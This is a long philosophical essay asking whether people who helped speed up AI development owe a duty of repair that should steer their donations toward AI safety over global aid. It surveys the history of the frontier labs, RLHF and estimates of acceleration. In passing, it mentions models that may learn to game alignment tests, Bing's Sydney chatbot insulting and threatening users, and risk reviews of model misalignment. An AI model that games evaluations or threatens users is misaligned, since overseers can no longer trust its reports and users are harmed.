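# Do people who helped speed up AI owe repair, and should that change which causes they fund?

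## The argument and its terms

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had founders, early funders or staff who feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some of those people are now rich and want to give money away. This raises the question of whether people who helped speed up a dangerous technology owe a duty of repair, meaning a duty to put right or prevent harm that their own past conduct caused or risked. If they do, that duty may affect where they should donate. Two causes that compete for the money are AI safety (research, policy and advocacy meant to lower the chance of catastrophic harm from AI) and global aid (giving that improves the health or income of the world's poorest people).

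William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, expected the rising value of AI companies to leave hundreds of people with fortunes to donate, worth billions of dollars in total (*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, 2025). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

Suppose two people each have $10 million to give. One is a former engineer who spent three years at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general models), where she scaled up models by training each new one with more computing power than the last. The other is a doctor with no part in AI. They have access to the same advice and agree about the facts: how likely an AI catastrophe is, what a safety grant would achieve, and how many people the same money would help in the poorest countries. Do they have the same reasons to choose one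 cause over the other?

Suppose an AI researcher and a doctor each have $10 million to donate. Her part in speeding up AI may be a reason for them to fund different causes. But either donation would buy the same quantity of malaria drugs, and a sick child would benefit equally whoever paid.

The engineer is a contributor, someone who helped found, fund or staff a frontier AI company, or whose research sped up its work. The doctor is a bystander, someone who can afford to give as much but has done none of these things.

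### The argument in five steps

The case for treating them differently goes like this:

1. Contributors sped up a dangerous technology.
2. Speeding up a dangerous technology creates a duty of repair.
3. Contributors can meet that duty by funding AI safety.
4. The duty is stricter than the general duty to help people.
5. So contributors have stronger reason than bystanders to rank AI safety above global aid.

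Premise (1) is mostly a claim about history. Acceleration means that powerful AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would have, so whether someone accelerated it depends on what everyone else would have done. The former employee may have accelerated AI very little if an equally good engineer was waiting to take her job, but a lot if she solved a problem that had held up the whole field. Assessing the premise therefore requires historical evidence about whether people worried about AI sped it up, and by how much.

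Under premise (2), a fact about the past creates a debt, but philosophers disagree about when this happens. W. D. Ross tied reparation to wrongful acts, while David Miller held that several other connections to a harm can also make someone responsible for remedying it. The former employee broke no law, and she may have taken the job for what seemed good reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprinted a defence of one such reason by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and far more effectively from the frontier. Suppose she believed this. Would she owe anything if she was honestly mistaken, or if she was right?

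Premise (3) raises a different difficulty, because repair ordinarily goes to a victim, as when a driver who dents a parked car pays its owner. Here the catastrophe hasn't happened, nobody can say who its victims would be, and a safety grant may achieve nothing. Someone who accepts that the former employee has an obligation to make repair must still explain why preventing a harm counts as repairing it, and whether an honest but unsuccessful attempt would satisfy her obligation.

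Premise (4) has some traditional support. Kant and his followers separate perfect duties, such as keeping promises and acting justly, from imperfect ones, such as beneficence, which leave a person to judge whom to help and how. Perfect duties ordinarily take priority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024). If repair is a duty of justice, it would seem to take priority over beneficence. Kant himself held that people who are rich because of an unjust government may owe alms to the poor as reparation, and that they flatter themselves when they call it generosity.

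But the general duty to help may also be very strict. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give to those in desperate need until they are only marginally better off than the people they help. On that view, the doctor already owes nearly all of his $10 million, and a duty of repair could hardly require the former employee to give more, though it could still affect where she gives. Testing premise (4) therefore means comparing the duty to avert a danger one created with the duty to rescue strangers from a danger one had no part in, when both require the same sacrifice from the rescuer.

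Even if we accept all four premises, the conclusion only compares two people. The former employee could have stronger reason than the doctor to favour safety even if both had most reason to fund aid, or both had most reason to fund safety. The step to (5) also makes several assumptions. Thousands of people worked on the same models, so her share of the responsibility may be too small to matter. She may also owe repair to the global poor, which would favour aid. A bystander who made money from AI shares might owe something without having built anything, which would make the two givers less different. The step also requires an explanation of how a debt, which is owed for a particular reason and up to a particular amount, can change a ranking of causes.

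### Reasons that depend on who one is

The argument relies on a distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason applies to a person because of who they are or what they did, so it may not apply to anyone else. An agent-neutral reason applies equally to anyone in a position to act.

A promise gives an agent-relative reason. Suppose a woman promises to drive her neighbour to the hospital on Tuesday. She has a reason to turn up that the man across the street lacks, even though he also has a car and a free morning. He may well have some reason to help if he hears that the neighbour is stranded, but he wouldn't be breaking a promise by staying at home.

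A drowning stranger gives people an agent-neutral reason to help. If five people who can swim are walking past the pond, each has the same reason to go in, which is that someone will die unless somebody helps. That reason doesn't depend on who any of the five are. Singer used a similar case, a child drowning in a shallow pond, to argue that distance makes no difference either, so a person in a rich country has much the same reason to help a dying child abroad as a passer-by has to help the child in the pond. Much of the case for global aid starts with this argument, and it applies to both the doctor and the former employee.

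Derek Parfit introduced the two terms in 1984, for a distinction that Thomas Nagel had already drawn under other names, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* recounts. Nagel's test is to write out the general principle behind a reason and see whether its condition has to refer back to the person who has the reason. For the two givers, with *p* standing for any person, the competing principles would be roughly these:

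- If an act would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, *p* has reason to do it.
- If an act would lower a risk that *p* helped to create, *p* has reason to do it.

The doctor and the former employee both have a reason to help lower the risk of a catastrophe. If having helped create the risk gives anyone a further reason, it gives one only to the former employee. An agent-relative reason like this need not be a matter of private taste or special pleading, because the principle behind it applies to everyone. The doctor would have had the same reason if he had taken the same job.

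Parfit noticed that people who share an aim can be in different causal situations, so that one of them has reason to do something the other can't do. The former employee probably knows which safety groups do serious work, and legislators may listen to her when they wouldn't listen to a doctor. If so, she may well have more reason than the doctor does to spend her time on AI safety. But this reason is agent-neutral and has nothing to do with repair. It comes from the extra good she would do, and the doctor would have the same reason if he had her knowledge and contacts. An engineer who had studied the same models from outside, and sped up nothing, might be just as well placed. The example gives both people the same advice as well as the same money so that a reason based on her expertise isn't mistaken for a duty to make repair.

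### Ranking causes

A cause ranking orders problems by how strong a reason a giver has to spend the next dollar on each. Because it concerns the next dollar, an enormous problem can rank low if other donors have already paid for the best projects. MacAskill gives the usual candidates within effective altruism as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and "meta" work, which includes building the movement itself. He wants to add many more, including the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. On this view, the order matters a great deal because some uses of money do vastly more good than others. MacAskill warns that getting one's focus slightly wrong can mean doing a tenth of the good one could have done.

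Cause neutrality is the principle that people should give wherever their money does the most good, whatever their history or attachments. MacAskill's example is Y Combinator, a start-up investor that is neutral in that it backs whichever companies it expects to make the most money, in any industry. MacAskill roughly estimates that 90% of its recent companies have nonetheless been in AI. A neutral giver can likewise put everything into a single cause. Neutrality rules out choosing a cause for any reason other than the good the money will do there, such as that the giver's mother died of the disease or that the giver once worked on the technology.

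Now suppose that both givers rank causes by agent-neutral value alone. A gift of $10 million to AI safety has the same expected effect whoever gives it, and so does the same gift to global aid. The value of each effect is also the same whoever gives, at least for consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes. On their view, as *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons* puts it, the value of a state of affairs doesn't depend on the agent's point of view. Parfit similarly defined an agent-neutral theory as one that gives everybody common moral aims. So if the former employee and the doctor have equal money, identical options and the same beliefs about the facts, they must rank the causes the same way.

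That ranking could put either cause on top. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the far future, tend to favour reducing risks to humanity's survival. Their critics answer that the present generation has stronger claims, or that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. These disagreements can decide where $10 million goes, but they don't separate contributors from bystanders, since a doctor can be a longtermist and an engineer who has left an AI company can doubt the forecasts. If two people agree on all of that, only an agent-relative reason can give them different rankings. The duty of repair is the obvious candidate, though a strict defender of cause neutrality will deny that a giver's past should affect where the money goes.

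### How large the risk is

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced systems cause harm on an extreme scale, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment case in October for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling misalignment out. They worked from Anthropic's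 report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November with access to much more private data, METR also judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low, but saw a plausible case that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. There is no settled way to measure any of these risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and notes that good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught models to game them. Some researchers and industry leaders nevertheless think the danger is urgent enough to slow AI development soon. Mowshowitz attributes much of the disagreement over Anthropic to how hard people think the problem is. Those who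 believe care and operational excellence will solve it view the company far more favorably than those who believe it will take much more than that.

A low figure for the models of July 2026 doesn't absolve the former employee, because her work also helped bring forward the models that come after them. METR's reassurance about misalignment depends on a limit that engineers like her are paid to remove, and that limit may not last long. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

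The size of the risk also affects both how much a safety grant is worth and how much the former employee has to answer for. If the risk is negligible, the doctor has little reason to fund AI safety and the former employee has little to repair. If it is very large and money can reduce it, both may have decisive reason to fund safety, whatever their pasts. The former employee's history is most likely to change her choice when the risk is between these extremes and the doctor, given the same evidence, would narrowly choose aid.

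## How people worried about AI helped build it, and whether they sped it up

Many people who feared advanced AI helped to build it, as founders, investors, employees and researchers. Premise (1) also requires that their work made powerful AI arrive sooner. The record of what they did is fairly clear, but how much later AI would have come without them is guesswork. Well-informed people's guesses range from weeks to years.

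### Founders and investors

DeepMind, the oldest of the three companies, was founded in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence and given talks warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer made wealthy by Skype, worried about the same danger and later took a stake of about 1%. Google bought the company in 2014.

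Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google. They wrote in their launch statement that the damage human-level AI might do was as hard to imagine as the benefits. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Critics of the grant argue that it reassured safety researchers who had doubts about OpenAI, and that it kept the organisation running after Musk, its biggest backer, left.

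Anthropic also began with a dispute. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, fell out with its leaders and left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a large donor to effective altruist causes, provided roughly $500 million of a $580 million round in exchange for non-voting shares.

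Tallinn doubts that this money sped anything up. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so venture capitalists would have given Anthropic just as much, perhaps at a higher valuation. He suspects the founders didn't want investors' appetite for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right, the early investors affected who had a say in Anthropic more than whether it existed. He is less sure whether the investors' names helped Anthropic recruit. He concedes that his critics have a fair point if they are judging a policy that several similar investors followed, rather than his decision alone.

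### Staff

80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic and advertised its vacancies. Its job board listed only Anthropic roles with at least a loose connection to safety, but a safety role can still speed AI up. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) is a critical history of the period that draws on his years at DeepMind and OpenAI. Among the people he hoped to persuade who replied underneath was Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose output they can't easily check). Marks agrees that some alignment research also makes models easier to sell. He notes that if nobody who cared about safety wanted to do that work, a company could move other engineers onto it. So a recruit who does it for the sake of safety may be freeing a colleague to make the models more powerful.

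Employees also took ideas between companies. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, knowing that OpenAI already had unreleased language models more than ten times the size of its published ones. Until then, DeepMind's leaders had mainly favored game-playing agents and simulated worlds. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving tipped DeepMind toward language models by telling his new colleagues that they were already in a race. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

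### Scaling up GPT

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018. Amodei, who oversaw safety research there, wanted a much bigger model. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he needed one capable enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. He and Radford worked together on GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

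Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand of the advanced chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers elsewhere considered a few dozen a lot. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued for going as fast as possible and then holding the model back, so that OpenAI would have a lead it could use to work on safety. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI was selling access to it by the middle of 2020. The safety researchers didn't all agree about scaling. Paul Christiano, one of the most influential, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

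In January 2020 Amodei's group also published a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas for how much a language model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. With enough data and computing power, each tenfold increase in parameters cut the model's prediction error by about 16%. This regularity gave other companies a reason to expect that a bigger budget would buy a better model. Amodei and three of his co-authors, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic.

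Ngo cited the paper as proof that Amodei would publish even work that plainly accelerated AI. He withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months, and one reader reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing them at all.

### Training from human feedback

A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. Asked a question, it may reply with a list of further questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training it to give answers people like. In the form that OpenAI used for its assistants, it works like this:

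1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them from best to worst.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
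4. The language model then practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the step-one model discourages it from finding odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

The reward model makes this practical, because it can score millions of answers after people have ranked only some thousands. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others showed that people could train an agent this way to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of what it did. None of those tasks had much commercial value. Over the next five years, safety researchers applied the method to language, first for tasks such as summarising and then in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Meanwhile, John Schulman's team at OpenAI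 built WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web, and several researchers joined that project because they hoped it would make models more honest. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, combined the two lines of work, and someone who was close to the team described it to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 but rejects the idea that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment. He and his colleagues meant RLHF as a first step towards ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Ngo replies that the next step more or less never came, and that companies have handed more and more of the supervision to AI models. Marks defends starting with the simple method, arguing that researchers who skip it can't tell whether a complicated one works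 for the reasons they think it does.

Christiano thinks the best argument against his work on RLHF is that he could have waited for other people to develop it and worked on something else, because most of the methods that were supposed to follow it didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected those methods to start giving interesting results on much smaller models, and underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred.

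### The case that they sped it up a lot

A UBS report quoted in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. The bank's analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Ngo ranks the launch among the events that have most accelerated AI, because of the billions of dollars that followed it.

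Other companies' behaviour before ChatGPT's launch is some evidence that they wouldn't have released a similar product soon. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but executives didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and didn't get them. Chinese companies treated large language models as one line of research among many. Critics who regard Anthropic's founders as "moderate accelerationists" rely heavily on this history, and guess that without OpenAI a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

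Hao concluded that the race could have started only at OpenAI, with its particular mix of money, ideology and Altman's talent for raising funds. That seems too strong, and Ngo, who shares many of her criticisms, thinks she underrates how quickly computing power was getting cheaper. The two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT suggest that executives wouldn't spend heavily until they saw a popular product, but they are much weaker evidence of how long somebody else would have taken to release one.

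The usual answer is that someone else would have done the same work. Ngo has a good reply, which is to ask who that would have been. Three organisations had a system like ChatGPT in 2022: OpenAI, DeepMind with Sparrow, and Anthropic with the first version of Claude. Researchers who thought of themselves as working on alignment were central to all three. Irving, who led the work on Sparrow, had earlier worked on human feedback at OpenAI. Each group could truthfully say that if it held back, another would go ahead, but all three might have held back together. The excuse is therefore weaker for the movement as a whole than for any one member.

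There is a little evidence about what happens when people hold back. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, makes models better at hard problems. A few outsiders knew about it more than a year before it became common and chose not to publicise it because they worried about speeding AI up. One researcher who had urged others to keep quiet is now unsure that this made any difference, and might not do it again. Other people found the technique anyway, though rediscovering such a trick is much easier than raising the money for GPT-3.

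### How much RLHF mattered

Christiano thinks that if nobody worried about AI had developed RLHF, OpenAI would still have made something nearly as good as ChatGPT by other means. In his view, imitation learning, which is step one of the list above without the rest, works nearly as well, and ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its underlying model was far better than those of earlier chatbots. He also expects that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

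Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that among other companies focused on making AI more powerful, only Anthropic, which largely consisted of the same people, had set up the method. He also thought Schulman was a poor example of an independent replacement, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI.

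Ngo also cites an experiment in which OpenAI's labellers, the people it pays to judge answers, preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This suggests that the training method was more than a minor convenience, since it made up for a hundredfold difference in size. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on labellers' preferences, so it had learned to please much the same kind of judge as those who rated it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, raised this objection, and Ngo accepted that allowing for it might reduce the figure a lot. The result also doesn't show how much of the gain OpenAI could have had from imitation alone.

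Two other comparisons come closer to answering that question. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, on good examples, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the improvement was real but modest, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data. At least one user who had tried hard to get good dialogue from the older model found ChatGPT strikingly better. Habryka's example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened people. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, a chatbot made by the next best method was barely fit to sell, a problem that average scores on routine test questions wouldn't show.

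Most of the acceleration may have come from work other than RLHF. Christiano wrote that the big argument for a negative impact is that safety-minded people helped train language models in the first place, which would shift attention from his own research to the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ngo still finds his defence suspect. Christiano's original version left out ChatGPT and didn't deal with the InstructGPT result, which Ngo thinks any assessment of RLHF's effects should discuss. These gaps are a reason to distrust Christiano's judgement of his own work, but they don't show by how many weeks or months that work sped up AI.

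### Estimates in weeks and years

Habryka initially estimated that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought this absurdly high until he learned that Habryka put total investment for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made the addition only 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

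Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, so each dollar would count for three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor would give three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between Google and Microsoft, which raises the average.

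Christiano raised another objection, which he then partly withdrew. He argued that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, the founding of OpenAI, Google's decisions and other events should get credit too, and the credits would add up to more than the total variation in investment. But when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many people can therefore each have made a large difference without double counting.

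Larger estimates exist, but they have less support. One reader of *What just happened?* put the effect of the whole AI safety community at 24 to 48 months at most, because unrelated organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012. The critics' figure of at least a few years for OpenAI is also a guess, and it concerns the arrival of a chatbot, which may have been brought forward by more than the arrival of AGI. These estimates contradict Christiano's less than they seem to, because he was imagining a world without one product launch, in which OpenAI still existed and would soon have released GPT-4, while the others were imagining a world without an entire company or movement.

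The two most careful estimates differ by a factor of between two and sixteen, even for ChatGPT's launch alone. Christiano and Habryka made them in early 2023, before most of the spending on AI. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. An estimate based on $10 billion may now look small, though the more of this investment would have happened anyway, the less of it ChatGPT caused.

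### The overhang argument

Some people at OpenAI thought that speeding AI up would make it safer. Their argument relied on the idea of a hardware overhang, which is computing power that nobody has yet put to use in AI. Suppose researchers have to build ten models, each much larger than the last, to get from a harmless system to a dangerous one. If they start now, they have to wait a year for new chips before each step, so they reach the dangerous system in year ten. If they start in year ten, when chips are cheap and plentiful, they might take all ten steps in two years and reach it in year twelve. Starting early brings the danger two years closer, but gives everyone ten years instead of two to study the systems in between and pass laws about them.

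Christiano applied the same reasoning to RLHF. He argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. He would also prefer the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because fewer organisations could afford one and a sudden tenfold increase from that level would be harder.

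The overhang argument assumes that the supply of chips doesn't depend much on how fast AI advances, but AI's success has drawn enormous sums into chips and data centres. Altman made the argument publicly, then set out to raise huge amounts of money for new chip factories, which would make any future overhang bigger. Ngo was at OpenAI when Altman was making the argument, and felt deceived when he heard about the factories. He also noticed that people kept applying the argument to whatever they were working on. Those who sped up algorithms assumed that a shortage of chips would slow things down later, and those who sped up investment assumed that something else would. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", and the reasoning fails if every input is being sped up by someone, because no bottleneck is then left to slow progress.

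His last objection is that many safety researchers now think AI systems that improve their own software could advance very quickly without any new chips, in which case using up the spare hardware gave no protection. Defenders reply that he has misread the argument. They always accepted that AI would arrive sooner, but claimed that it would advance more slowly once it was dangerous. They say this still holds for systems that improve their own software, because those systems would have fewer chips to run on. That reply seems right, but the rapid stage now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip supply, which is close to the worst case for anyone who hoped to have used up the surplus by then.

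Christiano's view of OpenAI is more mixed than either side's summary of it. Writing before GPT-4 came out, he thought the overhang effect had been real, and that slowing it had probably done more good than the extra safety research people would have managed in a slower world. But he judged that faster progress had done greater harm by leaving the safety community less time to grow. He concluded that OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI and hadn't taken the harm seriously enough, and that its staff's arguments to the contrary were probably in large part motivated reasoning. He also thought critics on LessWrong exaggerated the damage, and he left open whether OpenAI's other effects were good or bad.

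### Was it worth it?

Other defenders accept that contributors sped AI up but argue that the world benefited in return. They say that if the companies most worried about the risk had slowed down, companies that dismissed it would have taken the lead. A dangerous system built in 2040 by people who will try whatever safety measures exist may be better than one built in 2044 by people who won't. Cautious companies also employ safety teams, give them access to the newest models and lend weight to warnings that governments might otherwise ignore. After Anthropic published its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, OpenAI and DeepMind published their own.

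Marks thinks today's systems could easily have been worse. They mostly don't cause the serious harm they are capable of, much of their reasoning is in readable language, and they are useful for safety research. He gives past alignment work part of the credit. Ngo agrees that things have gone better than many expected, but attributes most of this to luck. The disagreement is hard to settle because we can't observe how the decade would have gone with different people in charge. However, the plan to keep a careful company in the lead has a poor record. That company was supposed to be DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, and each new attempt added a competitor. Anthropic did show restraint in 2022, when it had a working version of Claude months before ChatGPT and chose not to release it, but OpenAI launched first and the race began anyway. One of Ngo's readers wishes Anthropic had released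 Claude then, so that it would have won the users who never try anything but ChatGPT. Another thinks an earlier launch would have given Anthropic more public influence, but leaves open whether it would have used that influence better than OpenAI did.

Another argument for acceleration doesn't depend on safety. Advanced AI may cure diseases, and everyone who dies before it arrives misses the cure. Some effective altruists think this is reason enough to want AI soon, provided that companies take adequate precautions. In a rough comparison, Christiano noted that about 1% of people die each year and guessed that bringing AI forward by a year lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%. For someone who cares only about people now alive, the two are close enough that a faster pace could be better. For a longtermist, the risk far outweighs the benefit. If humanity could otherwise flourish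 for a million years, a 1% chance of losing that future means an average loss of 10,000 years, compared with a gain of one year.

By the same guess of 1% a year, four weeks of acceleration would lower the chance of survival by up to 0.08 percentage points, which in a world of eight billion people is as bad as six million deaths. If AI ended most deaths, getting it four weeks sooner could save about as many people. So even on Christiano's estimate, the lowest anyone in this dispute has defended in detail, the stakes of ChatGPT's launch were very large, and people who agree on every figure could disagree about whether it did harm. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for a single engineer who spent three years scaling up models.

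## When a past contribution creates a duty of repair

Suppose the former employee's three years of scaling up models did bring powerful AI closer, if only by a few days. Premise (2) then implies that she has a duty of repair. Whether she does depends on what makes a past act create such a duty, and on some accounts she has none.

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) sorted duties by the facts they rest on. A person who makes a promise has a duty to keep it, and a person who accepts a service has a duty of gratitude. The duty of beneficence rests only on the fact that we could improve other people's lives. The duty of reparation rests on "a previous wrongful act". Ross called all of these prima facie duties, meaning each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it.

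The former employee might owe repair even if she did nothing wrong. A few pages later, Ross traces the same duty to injuries a person inflicts on others, and doesn't add that they have to be wrongful. He also thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress must still make it up somehow to the person he let down. And in Ross's view, whether an act was right depends on the facts, including facts the agent didn't have, so someone who acts on the best available evidence can do the wrong thing without being to blame. An engineer could therefore take a job for excellent reasons, make the world more dangerous, and still fall under Ross's duty of reparation.

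Ross thought the duty of repair could also give people an extra reason to correct the injustices of an economic system that they had "not indeed created, but taken part in and assented to". Someone who joins an AI company years after its founding is in roughly the same position.

### Six ties to a harm

David Miller approached the problem from the other end. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) he began with a bad situation and asked who has a special obligation to put it right, which he called remedial responsibility. His answer was that several kinds of tie can link a person to someone else's plight. His 2007 book has six of them, according to Dzah, and Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, gives short definitions of the same six. Suppose a spark from a barbecue burns down a neighbour's shed:

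- Causal responsibility means contributing to the harm in a merely causal way, like a guest who trips over the dog and knocks the grill.
- Outcome responsibility means that the harm counts as one's own doing, with or without blame. The host has it even if he lit the barbecue on a still evening, well away from the fence.
- Moral responsibility means being to blame. The host has this too if he lit the barbecue in a high wind after the neighbour had warned him.
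- Benefit links the harm to the woman next door, whose vegetables now get the afternoon sun.
- Capacity links it to the carpenter across the road, who could build a new shed in a weekend.
- Community links it to the shed owner's brother, or to the other members of her gardening club.

Miller pointed out that capacity combines how effective a helper would be with how great a burden helping would be. The strongest swimmer on a beach may also be terrified of the water. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post about this passage, rejects the second element, holding that if two people can save a drowning child equally well, they have equally strong obligations, even if only one of them would ruin her clothes. The dispute makes no difference for the doctor and the former employee, because each has $10 million and would be equally effective in giving it away. They don't differ in community either.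 They may differ in benefit, depending on where their money came from, which a later section discusses. Otherwise, they differ only in that the former employee contributed to the danger and was perhaps at fault.

Miller's theory gives premise (2) only limited support. According to Dzah, Miller weighs the six ties equally, so having caused a harm is only one of several reasons to make someone remedy it. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that states that caused suffering and are to blame for it could escape any duty to relieve it. This follows from Miller's starting point, which Brooks quotes, that it is morally intolerable to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we have to hold somebody responsible. If the aim is to get help to the victims, a rich and capable bystander may do as well as the culprit. Showing that contributors in particular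 owe something therefore requires an argument about contribution itself.

### An expert survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own area, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI models typically got a median of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public and others affected by AI got 2 or 3 for most risks, though the experts thought them among the most vulnerable.

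The ratings are hard to use here because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things: obligation (how far an actor should take the lead), capability (its skills and resources), and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). Each expert gave a single number for all three, which Saeri and colleagues list among the study's limitations. Philosophers have good reason to keep these apart. Governments scored about as high as the companies, although they don't build the models. An expert may have given a regulator a 5 for its powers and a company a 5 for its products, so a high score can't be evidence that an actor created the danger.

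The panel was also rating types of organisation on their responsibility for dealing with a risk from now on. It did not assess individuals, such as an engineer who has left or a donor who gave money in 2017. Saeri and colleagues add that much of the disagreement over responsibility was about values, so more data wouldn't settle it.

### Fault, outcome and justified infringement

Apart from the other ties, there are three main views about when a contribution creates a debt:

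- On a fault standard, a contributor owes repair only if she acted wrongly, for instance by doing something she knew or should have known was harmful.
- On an outcome standard, which lawyers call strict liability, she owes repair if her action caused the harm, whatever she knew.
- On a justified-infringement standard, she can owe repair even for something she was right to do, if she did it at the expense of someone else's rights.

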